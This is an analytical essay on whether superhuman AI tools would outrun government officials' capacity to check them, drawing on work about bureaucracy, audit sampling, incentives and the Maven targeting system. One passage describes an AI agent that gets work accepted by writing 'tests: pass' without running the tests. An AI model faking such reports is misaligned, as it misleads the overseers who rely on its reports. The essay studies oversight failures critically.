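A filter leaves the hierarchy as it is, but Bullock and colleagues ask what would happen if artificial general intelligence did most of the hierarchy's work. They imagine AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work, and argue that it could ease the limits behind Simon's bounded rationality.

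In one example, an AI system takes over the work of a policy analyst. It sends out several sub-agents at once. One reviews licensing rules, another checks case law and another contacts outsiders for data. The system reconciles their results into a single recommendation, which an administrator approves or rejects. In a government with forty separate tools, each tool does one task and officials have to combine the results themselves.

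Bullock and colleagues describe two forms that such a government could take. An agency might become one vast system that runs copies of itself in parallel and shares information among them, which would remove most of the effort of coordinating between its parts. Or an agency might keep Weber's offices and ranks but fill the posts with AI agents. The divisions between offices would remain, but agents might share information and bargain across them with far less effort than people do. Bullock and colleagues call some of these possibilities speculative, including budgets that agents negotiate between agencies. They also warn that control may end up with very few people unless governments deliberately spread it.

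AI of this kind would outperform officials almost by definition, but it is less clear whether it would reduce the workload of the administrator who approves its recommendation. An administrator who has to retrace every sub-agent's work saves little time, so the saving depends on having good grounds to trust the system that reconciled the results.

Ball (2025), in *Where We Are Headed*, an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how a chief executive's order loses fidelity at each layer of management it passes through. People misunderstand it, ignore it, carry it out half-heartedly or obey it in a way that defeats its purpose. Ball expects AI agents to end this loss for many business processes and greatly reduce it for many others. He also expects information to flow quickly and accurately between teams of agents and the people in charge.

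The effect could be large in a hierarchy with many layers. If each of six layers preserved 90% of an order, 53% would reach the bottom, compared with 94% if each layer preserved 99%. Ball writes mostly about companies, but he notes that AI agents are arriving as President Trump and the Republican Party are promoting the "unitary executive", the theory that the president has complete control over the executive branch. The legal research institute LawAI describes a government version, in which AI throughout the executive branch acts as a "cognitive proxy" that puts the president's preferences into agencies' decisions.

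A bad order would also arrive unchanged. At present an official who receives one can question or delay it, and LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* acknowledges disagreement about how far this is a proper check on the executive. Ball expects AI-enabled organizations to be more efficient, but isn't sure they will simply be better. He thinks they will probably be more top-heavy, and so more variable. More would then depend on the few people whose attention is already scarcest. Farrell and Shalizi reject this whole picture of bureaucracy, because so much of a bureaucracy's work is making trade-offs between goals.

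Caputo defends bureaucracy in a 2026 essay, which Broughel (2026) quotes and criticizes in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*. Caputo defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". AI could improve all four functions, so Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps to grow alongside it. Caputo also argues that AI could make an agency's decisions easier for outsiders to examine.

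In a note published with Broughel's reply, Caputo adds that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies directly. AI could then also raise the cap for people outside an agency who have to understand its decisions. For example, a judge with a small staff could use AI to condense a record of 700,000 comments and identify objections the agency had failed to answer. Broughel doubts that extra capacity will help while officials' incentives stay the same, and Caputo accepts that legal reforms are probably necessary.

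### Who checks the filter?

All these proposals put an AI system between the tools and the people who decide, and somebody has to check that system. A second AI system could check it, but then somebody has to check the second one. The checking has to end with a person, which seems to bring back the limit that the first system was supposed to lift.

But the person at the end of the chain has far less to do. If reviewers check 5% of the filter's 2,000 daily decisions, they make 100 checks. If a supervisor then re-checks 5% of those, that adds 5 more. The total never exceeds about 105 checks a day, no matter how many levels the agency adds at this rate.

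Most of these audit checks should go to the findings that the filter rejects, since nobody would otherwise notice a mistake there. The sample of 300 that works for ordinary error rates is too small here. Even if it contained no mistakes, almost 1% of the 1,400 findings rejected each day could still be crucial, or nearly 14 of the agency's 20 daily crucial findings.

Suppose reviewers instead open 100 randomly chosen rejects a day for 21 working days, or 2,100 rejects. If none is crucial, they can be about 95% confident that the filter loses fewer than 2 crucial findings a day. (If it lost 2 a day, 1 reject in 700 would be crucial, and the chance of finding none in 2,100 would be (699/700)^2,100, or about 5%.) If they find two, their best estimate is that the filter loses 1.3 a day, and they can be about 95% confident that it loses fewer than 4.2. That upper limit is about half the 8 a day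 that random review would miss.

This audit takes 50 hours a day, while opening every rejected finding would take 700. The 100 audit checks leave the agency with 1,100 checks a day for findings that pass the filter. If the filter passes 30% of findings, the agency can handle about 3,700 findings a day, roughly three times the 1,200 that reviewers could handle by opening everything.

Officials can also test the filter with findings they already know are crucial, such as old cases with the details changed. If it loses 15 out of 300, its true loss rate on cases of that sort is probably between 3% and 8%, and reviewers don't have to open anything new to learn this. When events later reveal the right answer, as they do for epidemic forecasts, officials can also build up a track record for the filter with little extra work. They can't learn much from either method about how the filter handles kinds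 of danger nobody has seen or thought of. The random audit can find such cases, though finding one may take weeks.

The audit also assumes that the filter and the world stay the same while the evidence builds up. If the agency updates the filter, the old results may no longer apply, and an adversary who learns to evade it in the third week will barely affect a 21-day average. A good overall result also doesn't show that the filter works for every tool. Spread over forty tools, 2,100 checks come to about 52 per tool. Even if all 52 are clean, the filter could still be losing almost 2 crucial findings a day from that tool. Reviewers can take larger samples where a loss would do the most harm, but they will then know less about the other tools.

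Even a very precise audit only measures the losses. If an agency must not lose any findings of a certain kind, it has to send all of them to a person, and the number it can send still depends on how many reviewers it has. It also has to recognize that kind of finding without relying on the filter.

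## Third view: the limits lie in goals and incentives, not in attention

So far, everyone at the invented agency has agreed on which 20 findings a day are crucial. Suppose instead that the treasury and the health ministry each have their own list of 20, with only 8 findings on both. If engineers build the filter around the treasury's list, reviewers who open the 600 findings it passes will see 19 of the treasury's 20 but only about 11 of the health ministry's, assuming the filter treats the ministry's other 12 like ordinary findings. If they had opened 1,200 findings at random, they would have seen 12 of the ministry's 20. Reviewers could raise the 11 to about 15 by using their spare checks on rejected findings, but only if they know what the health ministry is looking for.

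People who hold the third view think that such disagreements, and officials' reasons for ignoring or distorting what they learn, limit a government more than a shortage of reading time does. If they are right, a government could process far more information and still face the same main limits.

### Missing facts and conflicting readings

Galbraith attributed overload to uncertainty, or missing information. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (1986), the management scholars Daft and Lengel argued that organizations also face equivocality, or conflicting interpretations of the same situation. More information reduces uncertainty but may not reduce equivocality.

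Daft and Lengel illustrated the difference between uncertainty and equivocality with twenty questions, a laboratory game in which a player asks yes-or-no questions about a hidden object and each answer makes a correct guess more likely. An equivocal version would give the players contradictory instructions, or leave them to work out what the game was, so they wouldn't know which questions to ask. Daft and Lengel also wrote that managers facing uncertainty don't know the value of a variable, while managers facing equivocality don't know whether the variable belongs in the problem at all.

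The US air-quality standard for fine particles involves both uncertainty about facts and disagreement about goals. The Clean Air Act requires a standard that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Suppose a superhuman tool establishes that fine particles do harm at any level, and that lowering the limit from 10 units to 9 would prevent 2,000 early deaths a year, going to 8 would prevent another 1,500, and going to 7 another 1,200. Officials would no longer be uncertain about the deaths, but they could still disagree about what "adequate" means. One might take it to mean protecting a typical adult and another protecting a child with severe asthma, and the figures fit both readings. Further research might widen the disagreement. If the tool finds that soot is much more harmful than the same weight of dust, officials also have to decide whether a single limit for all particles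 still makes sense.

On this account, managers settle equivocal questions by exchanging opinions, usually face to face, until they share an interpretation. Daft and Lengel give the example of managers from engineering, marketing and production who disagree about their company's goals, a disagreement that no outside data can resolve. These discussions take time, so attention is still scarce. But a government can't hand them to newly hired reviewers, because the people who disagree have to reach agreement themselves, and they may not do so however long they talk.

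Better facts settle some disputes that look like conflicts of values. If another tool found a very cheap way to clean power-station smoke, officials with different ideas of "adequate" might all accept a limit of 7. Daft and Lengel treat uncertainty and equivocality as independent in their framework but acknowledge that the two are related in practice. It is therefore hard to predict how many of a government's disagreements would remain if it had a portfolio of superhuman tools.

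### Goals with no common measure

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a broader version of this argument in May 2026. They were responding to accounts of artificial general intelligence, including the one by Bullock and colleagues, that treat bureaucracy mainly as a way to carry out orders from the top. Farrell and Shalizi argue that much of a bureaucracy's work is choosing between goals that can't be measured on a common scale.

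A textbook that Simon wrote with Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson gives the example of the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War. The board had to weigh the needs of the war against the needs of civilians. In an invented case, plan A might yield 900 tanks and 2,000 tractors, plan B 700 tanks and 3,000 tractors, and plan C 650 tanks and 2,500 tractors. A tool can rule out plan C, because plan B yields more of both. But to choose between A and B, someone has to decide whether 200 more tanks are worth more than 1,000 more tractors, which can't be determined from factory data.

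Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who wrote that "you can't optimize a trade-off". That is true until somebody sets an exchange rate between the competing goals, which makes the problem an ordinary calculation. Governments set some of these rates. US regulators, for instance, put a dollar value on preventing a death and use it for rules on many subjects. A tool could also infer the rates implied by officials' past choices, which might reveal inconsistencies, such as a board valuing a tank at three tractors in March and eight in April.

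However, officials make these choices at every level of a bureaucracy, both when they set a policy and when they carry it out. A board that had fixed the rate for tanks and tractors would still have to weigh trucks against ambulances, and its regional offices would have to decide which town's bus company got tires. Farrell and Shalizi also object that nobody has a general way to measure whether a language model has balanced two goals well, but this is a weak reason to prefer officials, since nobody can measure it for them either. Schmitz and Bryson's point about accountability is a better reason, because the public can remove officials whose choices it rejects.

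Summaries can also favor some goals and groups over others. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain for the whole batch to earn a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was rigged. If a cabinet saw only the findings that an AI system graded "urgent", agencies would have a similar reason to package their findings so that they barely qualified as urgent.

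Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* calls for AI summaries of public opinion to preserve disagreement and to let readers trace each point back to the evidence. This would help a group that suspected a summary had left out its views, but it would help less if, as Farrell and Shalizi expect, people can't describe in ordinary terms what an AI model has discarded.

### Coordination without orders

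A city's road department hears that the water company will dig up a street in May, so it puts off resurfacing until June. Nobody gave either of them an order. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this mutual adjustment. In a 1965 passage that Farrell and Shalizi quote, he compared coordination to an iceberg, with central direction as the visible part, which may be only a small share of what holds an organization's work together.

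If Lindblom was right, better central control would help less than it seems. Suppose orders from the top account for a fifth of the time that agencies spend on coordination. By Amdahl's law, even if AI agents reduced that fifth to nothing, coordination would be only 1.25 times faster. Nobody has measured the real share, and Lindblom said only that it "may be" small.

Some of the distortion that Ball hopes AI will remove is useful. An official who bends an order may know something about local conditions that the people at the top don't. If a health ministry tells every clinic to stay open until nine in the evening, a rural clinic whose patients depend on a bus that stops at six would do better to open early instead. An AI agent that carried out the order exactly would keep the clinic staffed for three hours every evening with no patients.

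AI could help with mutual adjustment too. Farrell and Shalizi themselves think that language models could do much to combine knowledge scattered across an organization, such as paperwork in a Nebraska field office, statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. With such a tool, the road department could also have learned of the water company's plans months earlier. This would make adjustment much easier when offices only lack information about each other, but it would help less when two departments each want the street closed on their own schedule.

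### Officials who shape the numbers

Officials may also have reasons to keep accurate information from their superiors. Farrell and Shalizi describe how senior Chinese officials, unable to see what is happening below them, have judged provincial administrators by statistics such as economic growth. The administrators learned to "juke the stats", and their superiors looked for more reliable measures. Lower officials have also discouraged people from complaining to the central authorities, which closed off another source of information. The worst case came under Mao, when provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

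In principle, better tools could make honest work score higher than cheating. Suppose a month of real work adds 1 point to an administrator's score, while a month of padding the figures adds 2 points if nobody notices and subtracts 3 if an auditor does. If the probability of getting caught is p, padding adds an average of 2(1 − p) − 3p, or 2 − 5p, points. Padding beats real work only if p is below 20%, so a tool that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30% would remove the reason to cheat.

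China's Zero Trust system was a tool of roughly this kind. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that the system compared records from over 150 official databases and identified 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for them to tolerate.

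This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because the system produced its findings and officials had strong reasons to get rid of it. If officials in the invented agency block 60% of what reviewers check, 1,200 checks a day lead to 480 actions, and doubling the checks doubles the actions to 960. Blocking a fixed share wastes much of the capacity, but extra capacity still helps. Incentives would cap the output of a whole portfolio only if officials tolerated a limited number of unwelcome findings and shut the tool down when it exceeded that number. Zero Trust fits this second pattern, though a single case can't show how common it is.

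Officials may not always be able to shut the tools down. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out bureaucrats who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate. Nagawa regards such bureaucrats as a protection for democracy, so removing this limit could be a serious loss. Gunitsky expects the ruler's problem to move to the engineers who maintain the systems. They can decide which threats the ruler hears about, and the ruler can't judge their technical work. There are far fewer engineers than there were bureaucrats, so each has more power over what the ruler sees.

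### Better justifications and cheaper comments

Elected governments have incentive problems too. The economist Broughel objects that Caputo's case for AI in bureaucracy covers what agencies can do but not what their officials want to do. He focuses on notice-and-comment rulemaking, which US agencies have followed under the Administrative Procedure Act since 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, considers them and explains its final decision. Courts can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant comment.

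Broughel thinks that this public process is largely a formality and that officials mostly shape decisions elsewhere. If he is right, an agency with more capacity could use that capacity to write better justifications for what it had already decided. The result would be "scrutability theater", in which the reasoning that the public can examine isn't the reasoning that led to the decision. He also cites contrary evidence from a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 program offices, almost all of which said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules. But the agencies were describing their own conduct, and they could have made some changes to a rule even if they had settled its main content in advance.

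The danger is that judges may learn less from an agency's explanation when AI helps write it. In an invented example, half of all rules are sound. Agencies produce a convincing explanation for 90% of the sound rules but only 30% of the unsound ones, because bad decisions are harder to defend. A judge who reads a convincing explanation can then be 75% confident that the rule is sound. If AI lets agencies write a convincing explanation for 95% of rules of either kind, reading one leaves the judge 50% confident, the same as before reading it, however good the writing is.

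Comments can lose their value in the same way. A detailed technical comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably something useful to say. Broughel compares the loss of this signal to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons". Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. If 300 of 1,000 detailed comments come from people with first-hand knowledge, an official who spends an hour on each finds a useful one about every three hours. If 9,000 more arrive that look just as expert but contain no first-hand knowledge, finding a useful one takes about 33 hours. A company then has little reason to pay for laboratory tests to support its comment, because officials will probably never read it.

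Southern California's air regulator may have faced something like this. In June 2025, after more than 20,000 comments in opposition, its board voted 7–5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps, according to Canary Media. The agency became suspicious and contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they hadn't sent a comment, Planning Magazine reports. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake. The agency told Government Technology that it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion, and its spokeswoman wouldn't comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

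In federal rulemaking, at least, agencies are supposed to judge comments by the substance of each distinct argument, not by how many there are. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments they receive. Software can group 20,000 copies of one letter. A false comment with plausible technical detail is a harder problem, because it looks like evidence until someone investigates it.

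Agencies can make submissions take more effort or money again. An Irish body that hears appeals over environmental information stopped accepting them by email after receiving long, error-filled texts written by AI, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Appellants must now use a web form or the post, and each appeal carries a €50 fee. Paying a fee shows that the sender cares about the outcome, but not that they know anything about the subject, and the fee keeps out some knowledgeable people.

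### Can outside scrutiny change the incentives?

Caputo replies to Broughel that AI-assisted oversight by Congress, the courts and the public might give agencies better incentives. Some members of the public have already started using AI this way. In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Beckett (2026) describes building an AI agent to file document requests with the European Commission, which he complains often ignores such requests for months or years. If enough people used such agents, the Commission could no longer count on applicants giving up, but it would also have many more requests to process.

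Former federal officials warn that judges may overturn actions that US agencies took with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a related concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

Whether scrutiny improves decisions depends on whether outsiders can tell a sound decision from a well-written one. Suppose a rule takes three years of work, and the agency would start again only if a court overturned it. If AI helps courts catch 40% of badly reasoned rules instead of 10%, the expected loss from bad reasoning rises from about four months' work to more than fourteen. That gives the agency a strong reason to respond, and if the court mainly judges documents, the agency will respond by improving its documents.

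Besides judging the writing, an AI reviewer could check whether the agency had answered every significant comment, whether the studies it cited supported its claims, and whether the same argument would have justified the opposite rule. But it couldn't detect an unwritten deal between two officials. Caputo accepts that whether AI will make agencies easier to scrutinize is an open question.

Broughel would rather hold agencies accountable for outcomes, which avoids relying on their explanations. But officials whose careers depend on measured outcomes have the same reason to manipulate the figures as China's provincial administrators did. His remedy should work best where outsiders can collect the figures themselves, as they can for air pollution, and worst where only the agency has them.

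### How much of the argument depends on weak AI

Farrell and Shalizi base part of their case on what AI can't do. They cite research in which models turned into "hot messes" as they reasoned for longer, and they expect models to cope badly with anything new. Both doubts looked much weaker by late 2026, when AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Solving such problems takes long chains of reasoning and produces answers nobody had written down before.

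Their point that training for good average performance lowers accuracy in rare cases is stronger. But it compares the model's accuracy in rare cases with its accuracy in common ones, while an agency needs to compare the model with its officials. Suppose officials get 90% of common cases and 60% of rare ones right, while an old model gets 95% and 40%. A new model that gets 99% and 80% still does worse on rare cases than on common ones, but it beats the officials on both.

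It also isn't clear how well success in mathematics carries over to government records. A proof can be checked, but there is no test for whether one odd comment among 700,000 deserves a minister's attention. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argued in 2024 that AI is good at finding broad patterns in public comments but poor at noticing the rare, unexpected ones. That may no longer be true, but agencies would have to test newer models on comments to find out.

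The arguments about goals and incentives apply even if AI is highly capable. A better model still can't discover how many tractors a tank is worth. Senior officials can use it to detect padded statistics, but junior officials can also use it to make the padding more convincing.

### Which tools serve an agreed goal?

The third view is weaker where people agree on a goal and can measure success. Monge borrows a distinction from the book *Messy Jobs*, by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, between single tasks that people can verify and bundles of tasks that lose value when split up. In Monge's example of a bundle, AI may write 80% of a minister's briefing, but an adviser adds most of the value by cutting a paragraph and adding a sentence of political framing.

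Superhuman tools tend to fall on the verifiable side, because knowing that a tool outperforms the best people requires a way to score its performance. Disputes usually start when officials decide what to do with the output, as these examples from a strategic portfolio show.

| Task | Evidence of success | Choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw in a government server | The attack no longer works | When to interrupt the service |
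| Locating a submarine | Another sensor confirms the position | Whether to follow it, and at what risk |
| Detecting tax fraud | An audit confirms the debt | Whom to pursue first |
| Forecasting an epidemic | Case counts a few weeks later | Whether to close schools |
| Dividing steel between tanks and tractors | None that both sides accept | Nearly all of it |

For a routine patch, the remaining choice is trivial, and the cyber agency mostly needs enough engineers. But an intelligence agency may want to leave the same flaw unrepaired in everyone's software so that it can exploit the flaw against a rival. The United States has a standing process in which agencies argue over whether to disclose such flaws, and a tool that found a hundred times as many would increase the number of disputes proportionally.

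A better tool can also turn an agreed goal into a disputed one. In wartime, few officials would object to finding one hostile submarine near a port. They would find it much harder to agree on whether to use a tool that could find all of a rival's nuclear-armed submarines in peacetime, because the rival might fear a first strike and act before it came. They would also have to decide whether to admit that they had the tool.

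Combining tools makes agreement even less likely. Suppose that 30 of the government's 40 tools serve goals that everyone accepts. Then 435 of the 780 pairs, or 56%, consist entirely of such tools. For groups of three, the share falls to 41%. Even these figures are optimistic, because accepted goals can conflict. Everyone may want to slow an epidemic and keep the vaccine plant supplied, but the government still has to decide whether to close the border.

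## Fourth view: agencies will stop checking, and the cap will give way

An agency that receives 2,000 findings a day and has time to check 1,200 can let the rest wait, build a filter, or argue about which ones matter most. It can also approve all 2,000, and people who hold the fourth view expect most agencies to end up doing this. They accept that officials can properly check only a limited number of findings, but they doubt that review will hold the tools back for long, because an agency can always get more done by checking less.

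The invented agency's reviewers have 600 hours a day between them. A proper check takes half an hour, but with 2,000 findings they have only 18 minutes for each. If the tools return 20,000 findings, the reviewers have 1.8 minutes for each, about enough to read a summary and sign. They can still approve all 20,000, although they could properly check only 6% of them.

The temptation to stop checking grows as the tools improve. Suppose 90% of the 20,000 findings are correct, and the agency has the means to act on every finding it approves. If it acts only on findings that pass a proper check, it takes 1,080 correct actions a day and no wrong ones. If it approves everything unchecked, it takes 18,000 correct actions and 2,000 wrong ones. Approving everything does more good unless a wrong action does at least 8.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With tools that are right 99% of the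 time, the threshold rises to about 93 times. An agency with excellent tools may therefore be right to leave most of their output unchecked. But it needs to know how accurate the tools are, and it will learn this much more slowly once it stops checking.

Checking less is also the easiest change to make. Hiring reviewers requires a budget, and creating a self-contained unit requires a reorganization, but a tired reviewer can halve the time spent on each finding without asking anyone. Superiors notice the missed deadlines and overspending that Galbraith warned of, but they may not notice that reviewers have stopped reading the findings.

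### Approval without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar, who compared the rate at which decisions arrive (G) with the rate at which people can verify them (H), call the result a "responsibility vacuum", in which an organization has made an irreversible decision that nobody had both the authority to approve and the capacity to understand. Capacity means having enough time, attention and access to the original material to work out what went into a decision, how the system reached it and how it could be wrong. An expert with 1.8 minutes and a summary may have the authority to approve a decision but lack the capacity to understand it.

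They argue that review gets gradually worse as G rises, then breaks down. Below some minimum time per decision, a reviewer can't reconstruct the reasoning at all, and checking stops affecting what gets approved. They put the breakdown at G > τH, where τ depends on how complex the decisions are, how expert the reviewers are and what tools they have. In the invented agency, H is 1,200 a day. If τ were 2, review would break down at 2,400 findings a day, when reviewers still had 15 minutes for each. If τ were 10, it would break down at 12,000, when they had 3 minutes.

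Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate the threshold τ and say their argument requires only that it exists. The evidence from patent offices looks more like a gradual decline, since examiners with fewer hours searched less but didn't stop. A sharp threshold is more plausible when someone has to read the whole file to understand a finding.

If there is such a threshold, spreading the time evenly is the worst choice. A reviewer who gives 200 findings 1.8 minutes each learns almost nothing about any of them. The same reviewer could check 12 properly and pass the other 188 unread, which would catch about 6% of the mistakes. But if every finding needs a signature, the reviewer has to sign those 188 too, and the files won't show which 12 the reviewer checked.

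### What reviewers go by instead

Reviewers who can't check the work itself look for signs that somebody or something else has. In the software teams that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, the sign is a green mark from automated tests. The mark shows that the program passed the tests someone wrote, but not that they were the right tests or that the program does what the customer wanted. In one of their schematic examples, a system accepts an AI agent's work if the output contains the words "tests: pass", so an agent can get its work accepted by writing those words without running the tests. A ministry might similarly rely on a confidence score of 97%, or on three earlier signatures in the file.

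When something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the green mark. The mark came from automated checks, which relied on the agent's own report that it had finished. Everyone followed the procedure, but an investigator never finds anyone who both made the decision and understood it.

Romanchuk and Bondar expect extra automated checks to make this worse. Each new green mark gives reviewers another reason not to open the code, and a team that rarely opens it organizes its work around the marks. The argument is persuasive about responsibility but much less so about errors. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 findings are wrong. Reviewers who spend 1.8 minutes on each finding catch a tenth of the errors, so 1,800 get through. The agency then adds an automated check that catches 80% of the errors, and the reviewers stop reading. Now only 400 errors get through, although nobody at the agency understands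 what it is approving.

The paper's argument rests on assumptions, not on measurements of any organization. It applies to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, in organizations that require a separate signature for each one, favor speed, and make nobody responsible for the whole batch. An organization can change the outcome by changing those conditions. It can slow the flow of decisions to a rate people can verify, as the Irish appeals body tried to do when it stopped accepting email. It can put one person in charge of a batch or a system and hold that person responsible for the results. Or it can let the system decide and accept the liability as an organization. Romanchuk and Bondar think organizations drift into nominal approval because it lets them avoid this choice.

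They cite high-frequency trading as a historical parallel. Computers placed orders faster than anyone could supervise them, while people remained formally responsible. After serious failures, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far, but didn't require a person to read each order.

### Dropping the human check openly

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". After cutbacks, he said, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

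Rojas would allow this only with safeguards. Agents would have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and the agency would need a good framework for managing risk, an analysis of its networks, and a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. Staff would monitor the networks and tools continuously. He also wanted national rules for AI. He mentioned railroads and nuclear energy as industries that the country had regulated well.

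These measures limit the damage an agent can do but don't show whether its decisions are right. An agent that could only sort crop-insurance claims couldn't shut down the department's network, but it could reject thousands of valid claims without exceeding its privileges. The monitoring would have to cover the claims as well as the network.

At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, and said that whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences. That is a good reason to name a responsible person, but naming someone doesn't give them more time to check decisions. If customs still required human approval but lost the staff to do the checking, officials would sign off on decisions they hadn't checked. Under Rojas's plan,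 the records would at least be accurate, because they would show that nobody had approved the decisions individually in advance.

These remarks, made by two officials at a conference, are not their departments' policies, but they show that pressure to drop human review can come from shrinking staff as well as growing output. If the invented agency lost half its reviewers, the time available to review each of its 2,000 findings would fall from 18 minutes to 9, even with no new tools.

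### Targeting with a hundredth of the staff

Targeting is a much harder test, because a mistake can kill people. The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the software combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and marks possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result without switching systems. Previously, people had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

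In a series of exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

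A cell with a hundredth of the staff can still do more than a hundredth of the checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that before such technology people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people analyzing full time. Twenty people who leave all the collecting to software can do a third of that.

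Probasco reports that Army leaders also hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people divided all of these decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That would fall to 36 seconds if two people had to agree on each target, though they would have longer if several units shared the work.

### The Iran war

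The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. CSIS calls the first day's figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told Tech Policy Press that the pace wasn't necessarily due to AI. Planners can prepare the targets for an opening attack well in advance, so hitting 1,000 targets in a day doesn't mean that anyone had to review 1,000 targets that day.

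After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. By these figures, US forces were striking at most a tenth of the number the software could process, so something else limited the pace. It might have been review, but it could also have been aircraft, ammunition or a shortage of targets. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

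Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. On his view, Maven raised the number of actions without producing the result the government wanted, and faster review wouldn't have helped.

Feldstein also said that operators have very little time to make sure they are hitting legitimate military targets, and Manson thinks their ability to verify is eroding. Both are informed opinions rather than measurements. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined in April to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Outsiders don't know how many people reviewed the targets, so they can't calculate the minutes per target as they can for the invented agency.

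CSIS takes a more favorable view, that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous. Analysts still have to validate the AI's labels, and the software makes this quick. CSIS also reports a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from one commercial satellite company. Without AI, people would never look at most of these images. However, a wrong label on one of them might lead to a strike that wouldn't have happened if the image had gone unseen.

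### A school in the target database

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Years earlier, the US military had classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database.

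Under US doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target, and they must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. A separate, optional step called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

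Minab supports the fourth view only in part. Reviewers who relied on the database could have spent an hour on the entry without learning that the building was a school. That fits Romanchuk and Bondar's point that people need access to original material as well as time. But the outdated entry and the unconnected tool were failures of record-keeping that began years before the war. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. People have also made deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

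An earlier case shows how little a human decision may add. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two of the three men inside died. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. In the middle of a raid, the commander had little chance to find out who was in the vehicle.

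### The military's reply

Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Cooper said in March that AI helps leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster than the enemy can react.

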